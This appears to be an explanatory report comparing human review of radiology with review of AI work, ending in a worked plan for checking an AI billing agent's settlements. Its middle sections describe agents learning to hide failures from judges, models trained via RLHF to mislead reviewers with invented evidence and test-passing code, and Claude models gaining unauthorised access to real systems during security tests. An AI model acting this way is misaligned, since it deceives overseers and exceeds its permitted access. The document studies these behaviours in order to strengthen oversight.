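Repeat scans give limited evidence about whether radiologists were right to reject the AI's flags. Among patients who had another scan within 30 days of a rejected flag, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in 31% of cases. The published percentages imply that this was eight of 26 patients, and some of those clots could have formed after the first scan.

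A clear repeat scan doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans, presumably because treatment had dissolved many of the clots.

Radiologists who paid moderate attention to the AI's flags accepted its findings most often. The software measured attention only crudely, by recording how often each radiologist hovered over the image behind a flag. Those who hovered for about 26% of flags accepted 91% of the clots the AI reported, while those who hovered for 8% or 45% accepted about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the AI and the 45% group was examining its findings critically. If so, two reviewers with the same rejection rate could be reviewing in very different ways.

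Radiologists also varied widely around the average. After five years, some still rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. But a quarter of the radiologists received 31 or fewer flags in total, so some of the extreme rates could be due to chance.

A hospital could test whether review had improved by mixing in old scans on which the AI's flag is known to be right or wrong, and tracking how often radiologists reject the right flags and the wrong ones. A company could do the same with an AI's warnings about code.

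### Seeing the AI's finding first

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's findings should protect it from the AI's influence. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start. The other eight gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them.

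When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw it from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The extra agreement helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. For the findings on which Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to disagree least, the results were:

| | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
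| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

On these estimates, showing the AI's answer first raises accuracy by two points when the AI is right and lowers it by four when the AI is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the review is meant to catch the AI's errors, only the second row matters, and there reviewers do better by answering first. However, the differences are small, and the groups had only 11 and 8 people.

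Answering first took no longer and kept the eight radiologists' initial answers independent of the AI, but they then made little use of it, although it was more accurate than they were. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, including about 5% of those that conflicted with it. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

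More recent data suggest that people don't always hold on to their first answers so firmly. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven medical studies in which clinicians answered first, saw an AI's answer (simulated in some studies) and then gave a final one. It includes counts of what happened when the clinician and the AI disagreed.

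| Task | Clinician wrong, AI right: corrected | Clinician right, AI wrong: answer kept | Accuracy of clinician / AI / final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 46 of 284 (16%) | 202 of 223 (91%) | 76% / 80% / 77% |
| Heart tracings | 71 of 173 (41%) | 71 of 83 (86%) | 59% / 70% / 66% |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 376 of 1,025 (37%) | 410 of 485 (85%) | 73% / 83% / 78% |
| Inflammation in bowel videos | 184 of 534 (34%) | 336 of 397 (85%) | 78% / 81% / 80% |
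| Severity of colitis | 174 of 519 (34%) | 494 of 635 (78%) | 83% / 80% / 84% |
| Bowel lesions | 827 of 1,078 (77%) | 954 of 1,494 (64%) | 77% / 73% / 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 38 of 47 (81%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 79% / 78% / 88% |

The final answers were more accurate than both the clinician and the AI in only the last three studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who would have done better to copy it. These clinicians seem to have relied on the AI too little. They kept at least 85% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but corrected at most 41% of their mistakes when it was right. Campagner and colleagues, who reported these counts, instead call the result a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its errors.

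None of the seven studies had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show which order is better. They do suggest that after the reviewer records a first answer, someone has to make sure the reviewer deals with each disagreement with the AI. A company could require reviewers to give a reason for every AI finding they reject, and send unresolved disagreements to someone else.

### Editing a report that an AI has drafted

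When an AI drafts the whole report, the radiologist usually sees its findings first. In *From Bench to Bedside*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a trial they ran in China, in which junior radiologists either edited an AI's draft of a chest X-ray report or wrote their own. Those with a draft took 119 seconds on average, compared with 147 for those without, and experts scored their reports slightly higher (4.37 versus 4.11).

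The trial did not use planted errors, so it can't show how many of the draft's mistakes the juniors caught. Juniors with drafts had a higher positive rate for pneumonia (55.2% versus 36.4%). Bai and colleagues think the AI made the juniors confident enough to turn vague statements such as "possible bilateral bronchitis" into definite ones. That may raise a report's score, but it only improves the report if the patient has bronchitis.

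AI drafts can be about as accurate as radiologists' reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found wrong sentences in 12.3% of AI-generated reports and 11.0% of the original reports. In a larger comparison, described in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026), reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, and recorded missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. When error rates are this close, the benefit of review depends heavily on whether the person editing the draft catches errors they would not have made themselves.

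Reviewers catch the highest share of errors when the errors are visible in the text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right in 200 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. The AI model GPT-4, now several generations old, caught 82.7%. A report that mentions the left lung in one line and the right lung in the next looks wrong even to someone who hasn't seen the scan, but a nodule that the AI invented may be consistent with the rest of the report.

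Radiologists catch many invented findings. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked errors in reports, some of which contained planted errors. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they marked 4.2 errors on average. Even if all of these were planted, they caught 60% to 84% of the planted errors. Of the errors they marked, 57% were invented findings and 9% were omissions. These are shares of the errors found, so they don't show whether omissions were harder to catch.

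The radiologists thought 71% of the invented findings did not matter clinically, although the researchers had intended every planted error to matter. Anyone who plants errors to measure how well review works should therefore first ask an independent expert how serious the errors are.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares several studies of omissions, not all of them in radiology:

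- Physicians in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, and about the same share of factual errors.
- Clinicians in a 2026 study by Bedi and colleagues had the source document beside them and found 50.4% of omissions.
- Twelve radiologists in a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues caught 61.8% on average, but these were missing words that they could notice from the report itself. Individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%.

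The first two studies used different tasks and different documents, so the source document may not explain the difference between their results. A fair test would use the same drafts, vary only the context, and report the catch rates for invented and omitted findings separately. Biro's result shows that omissions aren't always harder to catch than other errors, and that physicians can miss most of both.

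### When a human arbiter overrules the AI

Besides the triage described earlier, breast screening programmes have tested AI as a replacement for the second reader. If the AI and the first reader disagree, a human arbiter decides. The arbiter can dismiss the AI's false alarms, but the programme benefits from the AI's extra findings only if the arbiter accepts them.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used the past mammograms of 50,000 women from two British screening centres, and 22 readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. After arbitration, replacing the second reader with AI was no worse than using two human readers, within a margin of 5%. The arbiters overruled many of the AI's mistaken recalls, but they also overruled its recalls of some women who were found to have cancer before or at their next screening. The English arbitration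 data left out such cases, but the researchers could count them because they had followed the women for years.

Not every such decision was necessarily a mistake, since the tumour may have been barely visible at the time and further tests might have found nothing. The arbiters also made their decisions in a study, with no patient waiting. Still, the AI had picked out women who went on to have cancer, and its evidence did not convince the arbiters. The study suggests that explaining the AI's findings better could lead to earlier detection, although the extra evidence in Solomon's experiment did not help physicians recognise a wrong diagnosis.

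Using AI as a reader also gives arbiters more work. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) estimates that it would cut ordinary human readings by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943, but increase arbitration readings by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time would fall by an estimated 32.1%. The study's totals imply that it counted one arbitration reading as five ordinary ones. A company that replaces a human reviewer with an AI should likewise expect its senior staff to spend more time on disputes.

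Another British project, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), kept both human readers and used the AI as an additional check. The readers and the usual arbiter did not see the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI would have, two or three senior readers reviewed the case. These senior readers saw the area the AI had marked and were instructed to recall women even for subtle changes that might be cancer.

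This arrangement keeps the first human judgement independent of the AI, then has senior readers check the specific place the AI flagged. The senior readers know that their colleagues have already passed the case, which could make them too ready to pass it again. Reviewers of AI-written code have an advantage because they can test the AI's finding. If an AI warns that a change will delete customer records, the reviewer can run the change on a copy of the database and see whether the records disappear.

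## How people judge other AI work when they cannot see the situation

Even an expert may be unable to judge a chatbot's answer without knowing who asked the question. For example, a useful answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for a healthy student than for someone with high blood pressure. This is unlike checking a scan for a lung nodule, since whether the nodule is there doesn't depend on who ordered the scan.

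### Chatbot answers with and without the asker's background

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested how much missing context matters to the people and AI models that judge chatbots. They took 3,580 questions from five collections that researchers use to compare chatbots. Three AI models agreed that 1,881 of the questions (53%) needed more information. The models also invented a background for each one, with about nine details on average, such as the budget for a trip to Switzerland or how much biology the user knew.

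Judges then saw two chatbots' answers to the same question and picked the better one or called a tie. For each pair of chatbots, five AI judges judged the answers to every question, and three people judged the answers to each of 100 questions. In the comparison most relevant here, the chatbots never saw the background, so only the judges' information changed.

| Chatbots compared | AI judges, no background | AI judges, with background | People, no background | People, with background |
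|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o v Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% v 53% | 54% v 46% | 40% v 49% | 41% v 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v Llama 3.1 405B | 47.4% v 47.1% | 45% v 55% | 59% v 38% | 46% v 36% |
| Gemma 2 27B v Jamba 1.5 Large | 55% v 39% | 47% v 53% | 39% v 54% | 37% v 50% |

The percentages are shares of questions won by majority vote, and the rest were ties. When given the background, the AI judges changed their winner in all three pairs, although the Claude and Llama models had been almost level without it. The human judges picked the same winner in each pair with or without the background.

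The human result is weaker evidence than it looks because only 80 to 93 questions per comparison produced a majority verdict, and Gemini beat GPT-4o by only 40 wins to 33 without the background. Different questions could easily have reversed that lead. The AI judges may also have applied the background more mechanically than people did. They called a tie on 6 to 8% of questions without it and on fewer than 1% with it, while people called more ties in two of the three pairs. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI judges check off each detail and turn small differences into a preference.

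People also agreed with each other slightly more often when they had the background, but the increase was not statistically significant for any of the three pairs. The published percentages imply that all three judges gave the same verdict in 77 of 300 comparisons without the background and 93 of 300 with it. This agreement was low, since three people choosing at random between two answers would agree in about 75. Chance agreement would be lower here because the judges could also call a tie. Agreement among the AI judges rose by 8 to 11 points, and all three increases were significant.

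Some of the effect may come from the form the judges filled in. Judges who received the background had to check both answers against every detail in it before choosing a winner. A company that gave its reviewers the background without the checklist might see a smaller effect.

The backgrounds were also invented, like the clinical histories that produced the largest benefits in Loy and Irwig's review. Real users often reveal fewer than nine relevant facts. Each question had many possible backgrounds, so the chatbot that won with one set of invented users could lose with another. The experiment shows that verdicts reached without the background can be unreliable, but not which chatbot is better for a company's actual customers.

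The human verdicts did change when the chatbots received the background too. GPT-4o and Gemma, which had lost without it, now won. This setup tests how well each chatbot uses information about the user. A company whose users explain their situation could therefore pick the wrong chatbot if it tested them on questions without background.

### Doctors checking replies to patients

Expertise doesn't make up for missing information. The physicians in Biro's 2025 study caught at most a third of the planted errors when checking AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, even though this was a routine part of their job.

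Studies covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* suggest two reasons why such drafts are hard to check. The first is that the draft may not reveal who wrote the patient's message. Tse and colleagues gave GPT-4 messages sent from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17, along with their medical records. Parents or other adults had written some of the messages, and the model detected this in 76% of those cases. When it doesn't, a reply meant for the teenager can reveal to an adult something the teenager told the doctor in confidence, and a doctor who sees only the draft would find nothing wrong with it. The model disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases, but a reviewer needs to know who sent the message to catch these.

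The other reason is that the drafts are pleasant to read. In a small study by Kaur and colleagues, 49 health professionals rated ten replies by an AI model and ten by doctors. They rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and more readable, but found no significant difference in accuracy. If a busy doctor takes fluent writing as a sign of sound medical advice, they will check a fluent draft with a wrong dose less carefully than they should.

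### When hiding a failure earns a better score

Reviewers' verdicts can also change the system under review. Developers train many chatbots and agents with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce outputs that the program rates highly. If the people can't see part of what the model did, their preferences can reinforce the wrong behavior.

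Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the theory in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their main example, an agent has to install two pieces of software on a user's computer, and the person judging it sees only a log. The agent can attempt the second installation normally, attempt it with error messages switched off, or skip it. If an installation fails with the messages switched off, the log shows nothing about it, exactly as if the agent had never tried.

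Suppose the second installation works half the time (the figures are invented). Success is worth 6 points to the user, a reported failure is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −3 because the user will later waste time finding out what went wrong. When the log doesn't mention the installation, a fairly trusting judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the step, so they score the omission at −0.3.

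| What the agent does | Value if it works | Value if it fails | Average true value | Average score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, with errors shown | 6 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 6 | −3 | 1.5 | 2.85 |
| Skips the step | – | – | 0 | −0.3 |

Hiding errors is worse for the user but gets the higher score, so training will favour it. The judge's estimate of a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure may have been sensible at the start. But once the agent has learned to hide every failure, a silent log always means a failure, and the estimate is far too low. With these figures, reporting errors scores higher only if the judge puts that chance above two-thirds.

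Lang and colleagues prove that something similar happens whenever the behaviour that looks best to the judge differs from the behaviour that is best. For any behaviour, the apparent value minus the true value equals the judge's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The behaviour that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best one, so this difference must be larger. In the example, the difference rises from 0 to 1.35. The judge must therefore overestimate the agent more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, or both.

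An agent may serve the user worse in order to keep a judge from underestimating its work. In the paper's second example, a successful installation leaves no message in the log. A suspicious judge assumes that the agent skipped the step, so the agent learns to print a long, detailed log that the user would rather not have. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. A more suspicious judge therefore removes the reward for hiding failures but may create a reward for padding the log. It would be better to have the installation software record every success and failure in one line that the agent can't switch off, so that a missing line would mean only that the step wasn't run.

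The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Lang and colleagues also tested the two examples in simulations with an artificial judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. When the training method accounted for what the judge couldn't see, the agent learned the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. The team attributes one of those three successes to luck. The correction would be harder to make with real reviewers, because nobody knows exactly what each person assumes when a log leaves something out.

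### Wrong answers that people approve

Training can also make wrong answers harder to spot when reviewers have all the relevant material. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with two small models, one that answered questions about a long passage and one that wrote short programs. People judged each model's outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which version had produced them.

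For the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the model had picked the correct answer from two options. They could see the passage and the model's argument for its choice. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues trained a reading model in two ways, once on judgements of the reading task and once on general preferences between chatbots. The training made the models hardly any more accurate, but people's approval of their outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

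| Task | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Catch rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59% → 35% |
| Reading, general training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53% → 30% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | fell by 18 points |

The catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the fall. After the task-specific training, reviewers got more than half of their verdicts wrong. They reported that the trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence and consistent but untrue arguments.

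The three-minute limit probably made things worse. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read. The reviewers had the context but couldn't take in most of it, so they had to rely on the model's argument. An engineer with 15 minutes to review a 300-page log has much the same problem.

The programming result depends on how Wen and colleagues set up the training. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The model learned to write less readable programs that passed the reviewers' tests but failed others. Training on a fuller set of tests would give the model less incentive to do this. Current models are far more capable than the two in the experiment, so the exact rates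 are of historical interest, but the incentive remains wherever developers train on the approval of people who check only part of the work.

The experiment did not test code review on a large project, where someone who reviews only the changed lines can't see the other programs that rely on them. Its programs were solutions to self-contained puzzles, and the reviewers had the full description of each puzzle. The students' tests would not have caught a tidy change that deleted customer records a company had to keep. To measure how much seeing the whole project helps, a company could give the same changes to two groups of reviewers, one with the whole project open and one without. Both groups should have the same time limit, because the first will have much more to read.

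### What an outside evaluator learned from withheld examples

A reader of a company's safety report sees even less than someone who reviews a single output. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a redacted version of its *Risk Report*, an assessment of the dangers from its own systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also read the internal version.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, give METR's view of the part about models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public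 evidence suggested.

The extra context changed their view of one safeguard but did not reverse the overall conclusion. This change matters because the reason for a conclusion affects how long it will hold. If the risk is low because monitoring works well, it may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the models can't yet do much harm, the same monitoring could be inadequate for the next model. A member of the public who read only the redacted report could agree with METR about the risk for the wrong reason.

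This is one team's judgement, and nobody has a reference standard for how good the monitoring was. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and could not check it against the underlying records. They had more information than the public but less than the company. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions.

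METR had much better access for its second assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held around 15 interviews and studied internal data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

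The public and private reports differed partly in how they described an uncertain number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Like the summary that omits the tenant's break clause, the public wording was accurate, but a reader would naturally picture a number further below 2.

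Readers of METR's account have a similar problem, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Readers who know about the redactions can lower their confidence, whereas the user in Lang's example has no way to know that an error message is missing.

### What makes AI work harder to review than scans

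Unlike a tumour, a model trained on reviewers' approval can change in response to what reviewers tend to miss, as in Wen's experiment. Figures on human reviewers' performance therefore go out of date sooner for AI than for radiology. A catch rate of 60% measured in spring may be too high by autumn if the developer has since used the same reviewers' verdicts for training. The team should measure it again after each round of training, using verdicts kept out of the training data.

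In radiology, a second reader who opens a colleague's report may be persuaded to accept its conclusion, but can still look at the original images, which the report does not alter. With AI work, the same model often produces both the answer and the argument for it. In Lang's example, the agent also controls what appears in the log, so the reviewer has nothing independent to look at.

The missing information is also more likely to be bad news than it is in radiology. An earlier scan is usually unavailable because two hospitals' computer systems don't connect, whatever the scan shows, so a remote radiologist has no reason to assume the worst. But an agent trained as in Lang's example specifically leaves out the failures, and a company decides which examples to publish after seeing what they contain. The company may have a good reason for its choices, such as protecting its security, but readers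 still can't treat the published examples as a random sample, and METR's experience suggests that the difference can matter.

Patients' outcomes often show who was right, though sometimes only months later. Outcomes can also show errors in AI work. For code, this may take seconds, because a reviewer can run it. Advice is harder to check, because a tenant who gets a wrong answer about her lease may never find out. No one schedules a follow-up after a conversation, so a company that wants to know how its advice turned out has to ask some of the users later.

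Finally, copies of one model share more of their mistakes than human readers do, so a second look by the same model catches less, as the example of two runs of the same AI reviewer showed. Shared mistakes also reach more people. A radiologist who tends to overlook small nodules affects only their own patients, while a chatbot that misreads questions about break clauses may do so for every tenant who asks.

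### What makes it easier

One advantage of uniform errors is that finding one can lead to all the others. Suppose a chatbot has a consistent fault that affects 1% of its answers. A reviewer who recognises the fault every time has a 95% chance of seeing it in a random sample of 300 answers. The company can then search past conversations for similar questions, correct the answers and change the model. By contrast, when a radiologist misses a nodule, the hospital can't infer which of the radiologist's other reports contain a mistake.

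Reviewers need a larger sample if they often overlook the fault. If they catch it 35% of the time, as in Wen's reading task after training, they would need about 850 answers for the same 95% chance. If they lack the file that would reveal the fault, they cannot catch it with a sample of any size.

Reviewers can also repeat an AI's work, which doctors cannot do with a patient's illness. A developer can give an agent the same task again with one fact changed, such as whether the user asked it to edit the test, and see what it does differently. Many models' answers vary between runs, so a single repeat may not match the original, but ten repeats would usually show whether the agent edits the test routinely or did so once.

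The largest advantage in reviewing AI work is that an AI system can leave a complete transcript of its messages and actions, while a patient's record covers only a few moments in a long illness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how such transcripts can be used. The company was investigating cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed that the search had missed a set, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

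Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude examine the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A hospital could never re-examine this many patients, or go back seven months to see what a doctor did minute by minute.

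At one minute each, the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take a person about 85 working years to read. The company therefore had to rely on a Claude model to review the work of Claude models, with the risk that they share blind spots. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a very small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The team also knew about these four when it designed the search.

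The first search failed because it left out some transcripts, so reading the others more carefully would not have helped. A radiology audit that leaves out a ward has the same problem. Even a company with complete logs needs a list of every place its systems run to check whether a search covered them all.

Logs may also come to show less about why a system acted. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by Britain's AI Security Institute.

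A complete log of what an agent did can leave out what a reviewer needs to judge it. The Claude models had been doing security exercises in which the task was to break into a target, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. An outside firm had built the tests, and a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Commands that would have been a successful exercise in the simulation were an intrusion outside it, so a reviewer had to know the network's setup to tell which had happened.

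## A worked review plan for an AI agent's outputs

This section uses an invented case. A company's AI agent settles 10,000 billing disputes a month. About 2,000 are complex, for example because the customer changed tariff halfway through a billing period, and the agent gets 8% of them wrong. The other 8,000 are routine, such as a complaint about a late fee, and the agent gets 1% wrong. That makes 160 wrong settlements among the complex disputes and 80 among the routine ones, or 240 a month. The company can afford 2,000 human reviews a month.

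The manager wouldn't know these error rates at the start. If reviewers catch three in four errors, then in a trial month with 500 reviews of each kind they would find about 30 errors among the complex disputes and four among the routine ones. That is enough to show which kind is riskier, but not exactly how much riskier.

### What the reviewer receives

Suppose a customer complains about paying twice for March, and the agent refunds $60. Its reply is polite and names the right month and amount. But the company had already refunded the second payment on April 3, so the customer has now received the refund twice. A reviewer who sees only the reply will probably approve it, even though the error can be found in a minute by opening the account record.

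Each reviewer should therefore get four things that the agent did not write:

- the customer's request, in the customer's own words
- the account record, with invoices, payments, refunds and earlier disputes
- the company's policy on the date of the charge
- the billing system's log of which records the agent opened and what it changed

The reviewer needs the agent's settlement and its reply to the customer from the start, but should see any explanation from the agent only after making a first judgement.

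The log should open at the steps that moved money or changed the account, with the rest available to search, because nobody can read every step in a ten-minute review. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight* reports on draft AI guidance published in June 2026 by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets standards for financial regulation worldwide. In the draft, the FSB acknowledges that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them.

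The FSB draft also suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision and its interpretation of success. These records can help an investigator, but the review screen should label them as the agent's own account.

This plan assumes that reviewers catch 50% of errors from the output alone and 75% with the context. The company would have to measure both rates, and the assumed gap may be too large. In the experiment with subtle fractures, knowing the details of the injury raised accuracy on the fractures by only 13 percentage points. The manager could plant 100 known errors and give the context to half of the reviewers. If those without it caught 25 of their 50 errors and those with it caught 38 of theirs, context would clearly help, but the true gain could be anything from under 10 percentage points to over 40.

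Collecting the context also costs money. At the assumed catch rates, a review with context is worth up to 50% more than a review of the output alone. At that price, the budget would buy only 1,333 reviews, which would catch 80 errors in complex disputes, the same number as 2,000 reviews of the output alone. If the context raised the catch rate only to 55%, a review with context would be worth at most 10% more.

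### Which disputes to review first

| Use of 2,000 reviews | Errors among the reviewed disputes | Caught from the output alone | Caught with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disputes, once each | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| 1,000 complex disputes, twice each | 80 | 60 at most | 75 at most |
| All 2,000 complex disputes, once each | 160 | 80 | 120 |

Choosing which disputes to review matters more here than giving reviewers the context. Reviewers who see only the agent's outputs for complex disputes catch 80 errors, more than twice as many as reviewers who see the full context for randomly selected disputes.

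Reviewing half of the complex disputes twice catches at most 75 errors, because the second reviewer can find only the quarter that the first one missed. The second reviewer will find fewer of these if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. The company should therefore review every complex dispute once before it reviews any twice.

This works only if the "complex" label is reliable. If the agent assigns it, the agent may label a dispute it has misunderstood "routine", and that dispute would escape review. It is safer to have a fixed rule in the billing system assign the label, for example to any dispute that involves more than one invoice or a change of contract. A real company might also divide disputes more finely. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) lists the queue, the team and the class of issue as possible units for monitoring service quality.

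The table treats all errors as equally harmful and all reviews as taking the same time. On average, a review of a complex dispute catches eight times as many errors as a review of a routine one. Reviewing routine disputes instead would make sense only if their errors did more than eight times as much harm, or if each review took less than an eighth of the time.

How easily a reviewer can fix an error may matter too. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers by review value, which is the chance of error multiplied by how correctable and how serious the error would be, divided by the resources needed to review the answer. The paper tests this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Almost all the answers chosen by either risk alone or review value were wrong, but about 102 of those chosen by review value could be corrected from the available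 evidence, compared with about 43 of those chosen by risk.

Despite the gain, the review-value ranking left more of the serious errors unreviewed. The benchmark also had no human reviewers and gave credit only for corrections that followed directly from the evidence. In a billing dispute, a reviewer who can't work out the right refund can still stop the wrong one and phone the customer. The company should therefore be cautious about skipping disputes just because they are hard to fix.

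Complex settlements should wait for review because money is hard to recover once a customer has it. The FSB's final guidance, published in October 2026, calls for clear, risk-based triggers that require an agent to ask for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Here, the complex label could be one trigger and any refund above $500 another.

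The company may legally have to review more settlements than the arithmetic implies. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its March 2026 draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, that occasional spot checks are not meaningful human involvement, because some decisions are never checked. The 8,000 routine settlements would therefore count as fully automated. That probably doesn't matter for a late fee. But if a settlement could lead to someone losing their electricity supply, the company would have to either follow the restrictions and safeguards for automated decisions or have a person review every such settlement before it takes effect.

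### If there is money for 2,000 more

After one review of every complex dispute, 40 errors remain in the complex disputes and 80 in the routine ones. If the company can pay for another 2,000 reviews, it could review every complex dispute a second time or review a quarter of the routine ones for the first time.

| Use of the next 2,000 reviews | Errors present | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Complex disputes again, if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated | 40 | 30 |
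| Complex disputes again, if the second reviewer finds a third of what the first missed | 40 | 13 |
| Routine disputes for the first time | 20 | 15 |

The second look is the better choice only if it finds more than 15 of the 40 errors that the first reviewer missed (37.5%). In the studies of breast MRI and bowel X-rays, the second radiologist found about 44% of what the first had missed, which would be about 18 errors here. In the study of early lung cancer on chest films, the second radiologist found only 19%, or about eight errors.

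The manager can estimate this share from planted errors. If one reviewer misses 30 of them and a second finds 13 of those 30, the estimate is 43%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. That range includes 37.5%, where both options catch about 15 errors, so the manager can't tell from this estimate which option is better. The choice matters least when the true share is close to 37.5%.

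A second reviewer will probably find more errors if they use a different method from the first. For example, they could recalculate the bill from the tariff and the meter readings without looking at the agent's settlement.

The extra reviews could also raise too many false alarms to be worthwhile. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct settlements. The first 2,000 reviews catch 120 errors and raise 92 false alarms. A second review of the complex disputes would catch at most 30 more errors and raise about 87 more false alarms, while reviewing the routine disputes would catch 15 errors and raise 99 false alarms. Someone senior has to sort these out while customers wait, so the company might do better to spend the money fixing whatever makes the agent fail on complex disputes.

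### How well the plan is working

Suppose the manager plants 100 known errors in the first month and reviewers catch 70. The true catch rate is then roughly between 60% and 78%. This range, called a 95% Wilson interval, includes every true rate *p* that is close enough to the observed 0.70 to satisfy

|0.70 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 100).

The square root is the typical chance variation in a sample of 100. Quadrupling the number of planted errors halves the uncertainty, so 280 catches out of 400 would narrow the range to 65% to 74%. A manager could build up to 400 over four months if the reviewers and their working conditions stay much the same.

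Because the catch rate is uncertain, so is the number of missed errors. If reviewers catch 120 real errors, they have missed about 34 at a catch rate of 78% and about 80 at a rate of 60%.

The company also has to keep reviewing a random sample of routine disputes, even though this finds few errors. Otherwise it would not notice if a change to the agent raised the routine error rate from 1% to 3%, which would add 160 errors a month.

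Finding no errors in a random sample of 300 outputs suggests that the error rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% error rate the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.99^300). This assumes reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 70%, the limit rises to about 1.4% (1% divided by 0.7).

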